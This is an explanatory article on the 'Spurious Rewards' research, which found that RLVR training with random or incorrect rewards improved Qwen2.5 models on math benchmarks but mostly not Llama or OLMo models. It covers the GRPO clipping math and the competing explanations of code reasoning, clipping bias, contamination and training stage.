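# Spurious rewards on Llama and OLMo models: the finding of Shuyue Stella Li and her co-authors

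## The experiment: what was rewarded, and in which models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, the program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes correct attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Washington, replaced the correctness check with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, including a coin flip. Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly improved on mathematics tests anyway, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. Llama models (from Meta) and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly did not improve, and some got worse. The researchers took this as a warning about research that tests new training methods on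 Qwen alone.

Shuyue Stella Li was a second-year PhD student in computer science at the university when she gave a talk on the work in June 2025, according to the talk's notice, Cohere Labs' *Spurious Rewards* (2025). She shares first authorship equally with Rulin Shao, Rui Xin and Scott Geng, and the paper has ten other authors. One of them, Nathan Lambert, gives the students most of the credit in a newsletter post, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, and says he mostly helped work out why random rewards can have an effect.

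A blog post and a first version of the paper appeared on 27 May 2025, and an expanded preprint followed on 12 June. Shao and colleagues revised it on 25 February 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it for 2026. Some results differ between versions. Lambert's post in May gives the random-reward gain on the main Qwen model as 15.8 points, while the June preprint gives 21.4. Training length probably explains part of the difference, since the main figure of the earlier release, which Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* reproduces, shows accuracy after 150 training steps, and the June figure shows it after 300. The numbers here come from the June version unless the text gives another date.

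Several other groups had found that RLVR on Qwen models worked nearly as well with a single training example, or with no correct answers at all, as with a full set of labelled problems. In their blog post, Shao and colleagues asked where the training signal in those cases came from, and how little information a reward could carry and still be useful. To find out, they kept the training procedure fixed and made the reward steadily worse.

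### How the training works

*Tulu 3*, a 2024 report on training open models, introduced the name RLVR. Before that, reinforcement learning for language models usually relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, a short program that returns a reward when the answer is right. The function suits mathematics because it can grade the final answer without checking the reasoning that led to it.

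Shao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, to turn rewards into changes in the model's weights. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate "critic" network to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO needs no critic because it takes several answers to the same question and rates each relative to the others.

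One round of training, with the settings of the experiment, goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each of 64 questions, which makes 1,024 rollouts.
2. A reward function gives each rollout a 0 or a 1.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did relative to the other 15 for that question.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights in eight successive updates of 128 rollouts each, raising the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one.

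The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the 16 rollouts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If all 16 receive the same reward, $\sigma$ is zero, and the advantage counts as zero too. The model then learns nothing from that question.

For the update itself, GRPO maximizes an objective. In the form that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a later study of the same kinds of reward, writes out in full, it is

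$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns to text under those weights. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training questions and the rollouts sampled for them. $G$ is the number of rollouts per question (16), $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $t$ counts through those tokens. The ratio

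$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability of a token now with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the model that wrote the rollout, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the experiment used $\epsilon = 0.2$.

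Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the token is in a rollout with a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.6. Past that point, clipping makes the term flat, so the token adds nothing more to the update. If the rollout has a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.4. Clipping has no effect on the first of the eight updates, because the current and old models are still identical and every ratio equals 1, but it can affect the later ones.

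The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It measures the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Standard GRPO includes this penalty, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Shao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, partly because other researchers had got better results without the penalty and partly because pulling the model back toward its starting point would have made the effect of the reward harder to isolate.

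### What a coin flip does to the weights

Suppose the reward is random and 8 of the 16 rollouts receive a 1. The rewards' mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so these eight rollouts get an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and the other eight get $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. A correctness check would produce the same advantages on a question the model gets right half the time, but would assign them by correctness instead of at random. A random reward therefore still trains the model, because each update moves it towards eight of the answers and away from the other eight.

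If the split is uneven and only 4 of the 16 rollouts receive a 1, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and each rollout is equally likely to receive a random reward, so the expected advantage of each rollout is also zero.

Random rewards don't help just because most of the answers they reward are good. If most rewarded answers are good, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO treats a reward of 0 as a penalty. The same is true of styles of reasoning, according to slides on the project, *Spurious Rewards* (2025). A style that appears in most rollouts collects most of the rewards and most of the penalties. Without clipping, the updates would cancel on average and the model would change in no consistent direction. Clipping upsets this balance slightly, and the authors attribute the random-reward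 gains on Qwen to the resulting bias.

A random reward also produces some update to the model on nearly every question, because the chance that 16 fair coin flips all agree is about 1 in 33,000. A correctness check, by contrast, gives no signal on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

### The five rewards

Shao and colleagues compared these reward functions, each of which returns 0 or 1:

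- **Ground truth.** A rollout earns 1 if its final answer verifiably matches the correct one. This is ordinary RLVR, and the authors treat it as the upper bound on the quality of a reward.
- **Majority vote.** Before training starts, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong. A rollout earns 1 if it matches that label. The labels stay fixed throughout training.
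- **Format.** A rollout earns 1 if it contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that mathematicians and test graders use to mark a final answer. What stands in the box makes no difference.
- **Random.** Each rollout earns 1 with probability 0.5, whatever it contains.
- **Incorrect.** The authors label the questions by majority vote, keep only those on which the majority answer is wrong, and give 1 to rollouts that match the wrong answer. A correct answer earns 0.

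They call the majority vote and format rewards "weak" and the last two "spurious", though elsewhere in the paper they also call the format reward spurious.

The random and incorrect rewards should be considered separately. Take a question whose answer is 12, and suppose that of the model's 64 attempts, 30 end in 14, 20 end in 12 and the rest scatter. The incorrect reward goes to the attempts that end in 14. To get it, the model has to read the question, carry out something like a solution and state an answer in a form the checker can find. A rollout that trails off into nonsense gets no reward. The random reward, however, is as likely to go to nonsense as to a flawless proof. Lambert points out in Interconnects that, of all the rewards tested, only the random one gives advantages that are independent of what the model wrote.

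On that same question, the majority-vote reward would also be given for 14. The incorrect reward is, in effect, the majority-vote reward restricted to questions where the majority was wrong. It is much narrower than a reversal of the correctness check. *Reasoning or Memorization?* distinguishes an "inverted" reward, given for every answer except the right one, from a "majority-voted incorrect" reward, given only for a single popular wrong answer. A model could earn the inverted reward by writing gibberish, while the majority-voted incorrect reward keeps it close to answers it already found plausible.

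Two details of the set-up matter when comparing models. The incorrect-reward runs use only the questions where the vote gave a wrong answer, so they train on a smaller and presumably harder set than the ground-truth runs do. Some labels may also come from a model other than the one being trained, since the team's code repository, *Spurious Rewards*, includes incorrect labels that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct produced. A wrong answer that is common from one model may be less likely from another.

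The authors gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their standard system prompt, an instruction placed before every question that asks for the final answer in `\boxed{}`. The other models had no system prompt in the main experiments. The format reward therefore rewarded Qwen2.5-Math for following an instruction, but rewarded Llama and OLMo for using a box when their prompts hadn't asked for one. In both cases, the reward provides no training signal once all 16 rollouts contain a box, because the advantages are then zero.

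### The ten models

The group began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) specialized for mathematics. They chose it for its strong starting performance at a manageable size, and because earlier RLVR papers used it so often. The full comparison covers ten models:

| Family | Models | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B, 1.5B | base, specialized for mathematics |
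| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 1.5B | base, general-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 8B-Instruct | base and instruct |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B, 3B-Instruct | base and instruct |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 7B-SFT | base and SFT |

A base model has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An instruct model has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B after this one stage, and Li and her co-authors included both to see how SFT by itself affects later RLVR.

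OLMo has a second use. Its developers publish the training data, so when an OLMo model shows some habit of reasoning, or lacks it, other researchers can search the data for the cause. Shao and colleagues give this as a reason for including it. Nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen, and much of the later argument over why Qwen behaves differently is an argument about data that the participants cannot inspect. (Four of the fourteen authors, Lambert among them, have an affiliation with the institute that makes OLMo.)

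The models tested include mathematics specialists from Qwen but none from Llama or OLMo, so a gap between Qwen2.5-Math and Llama could come from the specialization rather than from anything the Qwen models have in common. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models are therefore better to compare with Llama. The main comparison also includes instruct versions of Llama but not of Qwen. The authors tested two Qwen instruct models separately, in an appendix on models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

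### Training data and tests

All the training questions come from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers. Each of the fifty runs (five rewards on ten models) lasted up to 300 steps and took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The authors kept the training settings the same except for the reward and the smaller set of questions that the incorrect reward requires.

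Li and her co-authors measured the results on three sets of competition-style problems. MATH-500, the main benchmark, has 500 questions on subjects such as algebra and number theory, and the score is the share the model gets right when it answers each question once. For AMC, a set drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions, and for the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the score is an average over eight attempts. They smoothed the final scores over ten training steps, but not the starting scores. According to the instructions in the *Spurious Rewards* repository, the results are hard to reproduce exactly because a different type of graphics processor can change the answers, even with random sampling switched off.

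The experiment uses two editions of AIME, 2024 and 2025. AIME 2025 appeared after all ten models were released, so it is the only test here whose questions could not have been in any of their pretraining data. Each edition has only 30 questions, which makes the scores noisy, and the authors caution that differences of less than about 2 percentage points may mean nothing.

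## What happened to the Llama and OLMo models

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 questions correctly. Shao and colleagues report that 300 steps of training with ground-truth rewards raised this score by 29.1 percentage points. Incorrect rewards raised it by 24.1 points, and rewards assigned at random raised it by 21.4, nearly three-quarters of the gain from ground-truth rewards.

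Some of these gains depend heavily on when training stops. The paper also breaks down the model's answers at step 150, which makes it possible to compare the halfway point with the end:

| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| Format | +22.0 | +13.8 |

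The first three rewards had produced nearly all their gains by step 150. The random reward was still adding points then, while the format reward later lost eight. If training had stopped at step 150, the format reward would have looked clearly better than the random one. The random reward's gain of 15.6 points by then is also close to the 15.8 that Lambert reported in Interconnects in May, which fits the idea that training length explains the gap between the May and June figures.

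The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2% and also improved with all five rewards. But the random reward took about 100 steps to have an effect and added only 4.9 points on AMC.

### Scores for Llama and OLMo

OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, and ground-truth rewards raised its score by 15.5 points, to 24.5%. The paper's opening chart covers the five rewards and training on a single correctly labelled problem. Apart from ground truth, none of these raised OLMo2-7B's score by more than 0.4 points, and at least one lowered it by more than 6 points.

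Shao and colleagues describe both OLMo models as "relatively flat" under spurious rewards. But the base model fell from 9% to below 3%, so it solved fewer than a third as many problems as before. The fall looks flat because the chart runs from 0 to 80%. The fine-tuned version, OLMo2-7B-SFT, started higher, at 21.4%. It also improved significantly only with ground truth rewards, and the format and incorrect rewards made it worse.

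Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8%. Training with ground truth or majority vote raised its score by a little over 7 points in each case. None of the other training signals in the chart added more than 0.4 points, and one lowered the score by 11.5 points, to about 25%. For the other three Llama models, the authors show training curves without stating the final scores, and they report that spurious rewards generally produced no gain.

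The majority-vote reward therefore worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but not on OLMo2-7B, probably because each model's most common answer serves as the label. If a model solves 9% of MATH-500, its most common answer will often be wrong, and the reward then reinforces that wrong answer and can be close to spurious. A model that solves 37% will more often have a correct majority, so the reward can be informative. Lambert similarly writes in Interconnects that majority voting may depend on how reliable the underlying model is.

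### What "fail" means here

Li and her co-authors describe the Llama and OLMo results more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that spurious rewards "often fail" to produce gains on these models. A heading in the body of the June paper uses the stronger phrase "nearly always fail", while in the lay summary for ICML they write only that Llama and OLMo "do not show the same behavior" as Qwen.

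These phrases cover three quite different outcomes. Sometimes the score hardly changed. Sometimes it fell, as it did for OLMo2-7B-SFT with format and incorrect rewards. And sometimes it rose, but much less than Qwen's. This happened even with ground-truth rewards, which added 29.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 15.5 on OLMo2-7B and about 7 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Rewarding correct answers adds only 7 points to a Llama model, so it would be unreasonable to expect a random reward to add 21. A fairer test is whether the random reward delivers the same share of the ground-truth gain as it does on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 74%. By that standard, it should have added about 11 points on OLMo2-7B and about 5 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but it did neither. The OLMo result is more convincing, because a score near 37% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so Llama's missing 5-point gain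 is not far outside the noise.

### Where the line between the families blurs

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the incorrect reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain from ground truth, majority vote and incorrect rewards was about 31 points, from a starting score of 41.6%. This is good evidence that the contrast with Llama doesn't come only from comparing a specialized mathematics model with general-purpose ones.

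Shao and colleagues report clear improvements on both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models from every reward except the random one. This exception seems to come mainly from the 1.5B model, since Qwen2.5-7B gained at least 16 points from random rewards in the opening chart. They also found that smaller models in general were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and they conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. Incorrect rewards thus separate Qwen from the other families fairly well, while the effect of random rewards also depends on the model's size and whether it specializes in mathematics.

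An OLMo model can improve without any reward for correct answers. In a further experiment, Li and her co-authors added a condition to the format, incorrect and ground-truth rewards. A rollout earned 1 only if it met the original criterion and its answer did not contain the word "python". OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse with the plain format and incorrect rewards, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when they included the new condition.

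Before training, this model wrote Python in 98% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. If each rollout has a 2% chance of avoiding Python, all 16 rollouts will use it in about 72% of groups at first. Every rollout in such a group gets 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. If exactly one rollout in a group avoids Python and also meets the other condition, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The training signal is therefore rare at first but strong, and it becomes more frequent as the model writes Python less often.

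Li and her co-authors explain the gains by saying that OLMo2-7B-SFT is bad at reasoning in code, so a reward that discourages code pushes it towards something it does better. Before training, 21.0% of its answers with Python were right, compared with 40.0% of those without. The gains after training are better evidence than this comparison, because only ten of the 500 answers had no Python, and four of those were right.

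The combined rewards had mixed effects on Qwen. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward stopped helping once answers with Python earned no reward. The incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, but its gains shrank on AMC and AIME. The ground-truth reward still produced gains. Qwen2.5-7B, like OLMo2-7B-SFT, often did better with the combined rewards than with the original ones. These runs lasted only about 60 steps.

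### Models that had already been through reinforcement learning

Shao and colleagues also trained three models whose developers had already used reinforcement learning on them. These runs lasted 100 steps and used only the ground-truth, format and random rewards. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, barely improved with any of these rewards, even ground truth. The researchers suspect that the earlier training had already produced most of the available gain.

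The third model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, is built on Llama 3.1 8B and had already been through RLVR as part of the Tulu 3 project. Training with ground-truth rewards still raised its MATH-500 score slightly, with limited gains on AMC and AIME. Its results broadly resembled those of its base model, which Li and her co-authors think is because the two share most of their knowledge from before reinforcement learning.

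Spurious rewards produced large gains on Qwen *base* models but not on the Qwen instruct models, so belonging to the Qwen family was not enough. A model may gain nothing from a random reward because it has no useful habit to strengthen, or because earlier training has already strengthened that habit. The ground-truth run helps to tell these cases apart. The Qwen instruct models didn't respond to rewards for correct answers either, whereas OLMo2-7B did, so OLMo2-7B had room to improve.

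### AIME 2024 and 2025

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from the ground-truth reward, 10.3 from the format reward, and 10.2 each from the incorrect and random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the ground-truth reward kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Each edition of AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The gains from spurious rewards on AIME 2024 equal about three more correct answers. On AIME 2025, the largest gain from any reward other than ground truth equals between one and two more.

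The authors speculate that the 2025 questions are less like what Qwen saw in pretraining, so that rewards which only bring out existing knowledge help less. Qwen may instead have seen the older questions themselves, a possibility that *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines. Difficulty may also play a part, because scores and gains were lower on AIME 2025 for every model. Whichever explanation is right, such small gains on the newer questions weaken any claim that spurious rewards made Qwen better at mathematics in general.

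Among the other models, only three showed notable AIME gains from any reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with the format reward, for example, and Qwen2.5-7B with the incorrect reward. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with ground truth and majority vote, as it had on MATH-500. The OLMo models didn't improve noticeably even with ground truth, probably because the test was too hard, so we can't tell from AIME whether spurious rewards are worse for them than correct ones.

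### Limits of the comparison

The random-reward result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the most support. Li and her co-authors repeated it with several random seeds (starting points for the chance elements of training) and found consistent gains. They also varied the probability of a reward. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, a batch of 1,024 rollouts averages about one reward.

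Li and her co-authors report no such repeat runs for Llama or OLMo. Each of those scores appears to come from a single run, so a particular result, such as the 11.5-point loss on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, could be quite different in a second run. The broad pattern is more reliable because the main comparison includes six Llama and OLMo models, and chance is unlikely to have hidden a Qwen-sized gain in all of them.

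A problem with the shared training settings is harder to rule out. All ten models trained with the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷), batch sizes and number of rollouts per question. This keeps the comparison simple, but Li and her co-authors began their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and settings that suit it may not suit Llama or OLMo. A learning rate that is too high could make an otherwise harmless random reward damage a model, and one that is too low could delay a gain beyond step 300.

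The training set-up may have a large effect on scores. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single problem, it reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while a checkpoint released by the developers of that method scored 71.2%. Shao and colleagues suggest that a difference in the training set-up may account for much of this 16-point gap, which is larger than OLMo2-7B's entire gain from ground-truth rewards.

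Very low starting scores are also hard to interpret. A model can score 9% because it can't do the mathematics, or partly because its answers aren't in a form the grader can read, and the general-purpose models had no prompt telling them what form to use. (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score is too low.) A low starting score also leaves less room to fall, which makes losses on OLMo2-7B look smaller than comparable losses on Llama.

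A low starting score can't by itself explain why OLMo2-7B didn't benefit from poor rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at only 3.0%, with less than a quarter of the parameters, and still improved clearly with the format, majority-vote and incorrect rewards, though some of that improvement may be better presentation of answers.

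## Why the same rewards helped Qwen and not the others

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the gap: useful habits that Qwen already had, a bias in GRPO's clipping rule, test questions in Qwen's pretraining data, and the stage of training a model has reached. These can all be partly true. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so an explanation of its gains has to cover both what was already in the model and why random rewards would bring it out. Most of the four cover only one of these.

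### Habits the models already had

Before any RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, stated the number it would print (10.816653826391969), and gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

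Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 35.0%, 28.0% and 29% in different places. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%, so the table uses that. The last column shows how many points each model gained or lost when the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change with Python prompt |
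| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | n/a | 3.0% | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −28.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | n/a | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

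Spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code even more often. With most rewards, the share of answers containing Python rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

With the format reward, the model had switched from plain language to code on 152 of the 500 questions by step 150, and its accuracy on those questions had risen from 23.7% to 78.3%. This added 83 correct answers, out of a total gain of 110. Averaged across the different rewards, questions where the model made this switch account for 58.3% of its improvement.

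Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved when the ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect rewards made it write less code. Before training, it wrote code nearly all the time, although it did worse with code than without. Questions on which it stopped using code account for 93.9% of its average gain. Shao and colleagues therefore claim more broadly that RLVR steers a model towards whichever approach it is better at. They suggest that even the incorrect reward can do this, partly because many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer.

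Code can't fully explain the improvement, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Python prompt raised its score to 64.4%, while random rewards raised it to 70.8% and incorrect rewards to 73.5%. Ground-truth rewards gave the best score with the least code, which appeared in only 47% of answers at step 150. Shao and colleagues found a second useful habit, avoiding repetition, by rewarding every answer that didn't repeat any string more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others or harmed them. They also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder Latin raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training.

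Qwen2.5-1.5B's results are the hardest to explain by code reasoning. Like the Llama models and OLMo2-7B, it wrote no code before training, yet it improved clearly with the incorrect reward. The reward against repetition did not help it. Better presentation of answers may explain part of its gain from the incorrect reward, but nobody has shown that. Code reasoning explains the Qwen2.5-Math results fairly well, but it explains the difference between the Qwen and Llama families much less well.

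### Clipping bias

Shao and colleagues use the clipping term in the GRPO objective to explain why random rewards would strengthen one habit over another, since code reasoning doesn't explain that either.

With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally strong on average. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, so that the negative side contributes $-\mu$. While a token's probability ratio $\rho$ stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, both sides count and they cancel. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, clipping removes the updates from positive advantages, and only the negative ones remain. Below $1-\epsilon$, only the positive ones remain. The expected update is then

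$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon,\\ -\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

The update pushes any token outside the range back towards it, and the range is proportional to the token's original probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. A token at 0.02 meets its upper limit at 0.024, after a rise of less than half a percentage point. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens almost at once, while common ones can keep growing, and over many updates the model should write more of what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write code, which helps it. The same bias acts on Llama and OLMo2-7B, but they have no such habit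 to strengthen, and OLMo2-7B-SFT has a harmful one.

To test the effect of clipping, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without it. They either switched off the clipping term, enlarged the update batch, or collected fewer rollouts per round. The last two methods leave one update per round, so the ratio of new to old token probabilities stays at 1 and clipping never takes effect. Code use and accuracy rose together when clipping was on, but training without it produced no reliable improvement over about 650 steps.

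Repeat runs made the result less clear. With the clipping term switched off, scores varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batches were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which alone could explain why their scores did not improve. Qwen2.5-7B usually wrote code but did worse with code than without, so reinforcing that habit should have hurt it, yet random rewards added at least 16 points.

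Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They used the same model, the same data and nearly all the same settings, but different software and a different prompt. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

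The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, and a small push in a constant direction can have more effect than large pushes that cancel out. The training runs are stronger evidence. Both groups saw unclipped runs succeed, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain. The groups got conflicting results from clipped runs, so it is still disputed whether clipping makes gains more likely.

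Chen and colleagues propose that the model's starting accuracy matters instead. Suppose $n$ of 16 rollouts are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, ground-truth rewards would give those rollouts a total advantage of $n(16-n)/16$, while random rewards give them zero on average. The difference is the "damage" from using random rewards. It is 4 when half the answers are correct, 3 when twelve are, and 1.75 when fourteen are. They argue that stronger models lose less and so are more likely to improve.

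They support this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its R1 reasoning model. With random rewards and clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. A Llama-based model can therefore benefit from random rewards once other training has made it good at mathematics.

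But the damage formula is symmetric. It gives 1.75 for two correct answers as well as for fourteen, so it predicts less damage for stronger models only above 50% accuracy. If MATH-500 scores stand in for accuracy on the training questions, the damage is about 4.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 1.3 for OLMo2-7B. The highest damage is therefore for Qwen, the model that improved. The formula also measures only how much worse random rewards are than correct ones, so less damage doesn't imply a gain.

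### Contamination

Qwen's pretraining data may also have included the test questions or close variants. A spurious reward could then raise Qwen's score by making the model more likely to recall the answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, examines this possibility. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), reports in a summary of that work that Wu's group found evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5 and built a generator of new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on the new problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Contamination would predict this result, which also fits the AIME results, where most of the benefit of spurious rewards disappeared on the 2025 questions. But the new problems are also a different kind of task from MATH-500. A habit that helps with competition questions might not help with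 plain arithmetic, whether or not the model has memorized anything.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which a model that had only memorized the answers could not do. But the model stopped writing code when they retold a question with a different story. It may have learned to associate code with a familiar style of question without memorizing each answer.

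*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), by Lecheng Yan and colleagues, looks for memorization inside the network. They gave models partial questions and altered the activity of particular neurons and layers. They argue that middle layers, which they call the Functional Anchor, retrieve a memorized answer, and that later layers, the Structural Adapter, adjust to it. Their argument is weakened because they treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, and a switch from plain language to code can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. They also found smaller gains on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, and tentatively attribute these to better formatting or ability the model hadn't been using.

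Chen and colleagues treat the gain on R1-Distill-Llama-8B as evidence against contamination. This evidence is weak, because they also say that both the Llama base model and the R1 teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Measuring gains on freshly generated problems would be a better test.

### The stage of training

Mao and colleagues ran such a test on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Twenty-five came from pretraining, which used mostly web text. The other twelve came from mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included school mathematics problems. The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. They trained each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones.

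Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards changed the score much. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints finished at 50% or above, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training.

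The best runs were not typical. The average effect at the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it was negative at four of them. Over all 96 runs, the average gain was less than 4 points. The table shows some of the random-reward results. In the rows marked "random tokens", the researchers kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with gibberish.

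| Starting model | Training text | Runs | Start | Average after | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, end of pretraining | problems | 8 | 2.5% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| OLMo-2, early mid-training | problems | 8 | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| OLMo-2, end of mid-training | problems | 32 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2, end of mid-training | random tokens | 32 | 20.5% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-3, end of mid-training | problems | 8 | 30.0% | 47.7% | 90.0% |
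| Qwen2.5-7B | random tokens | 8 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random tokens | 8 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 64.0% |

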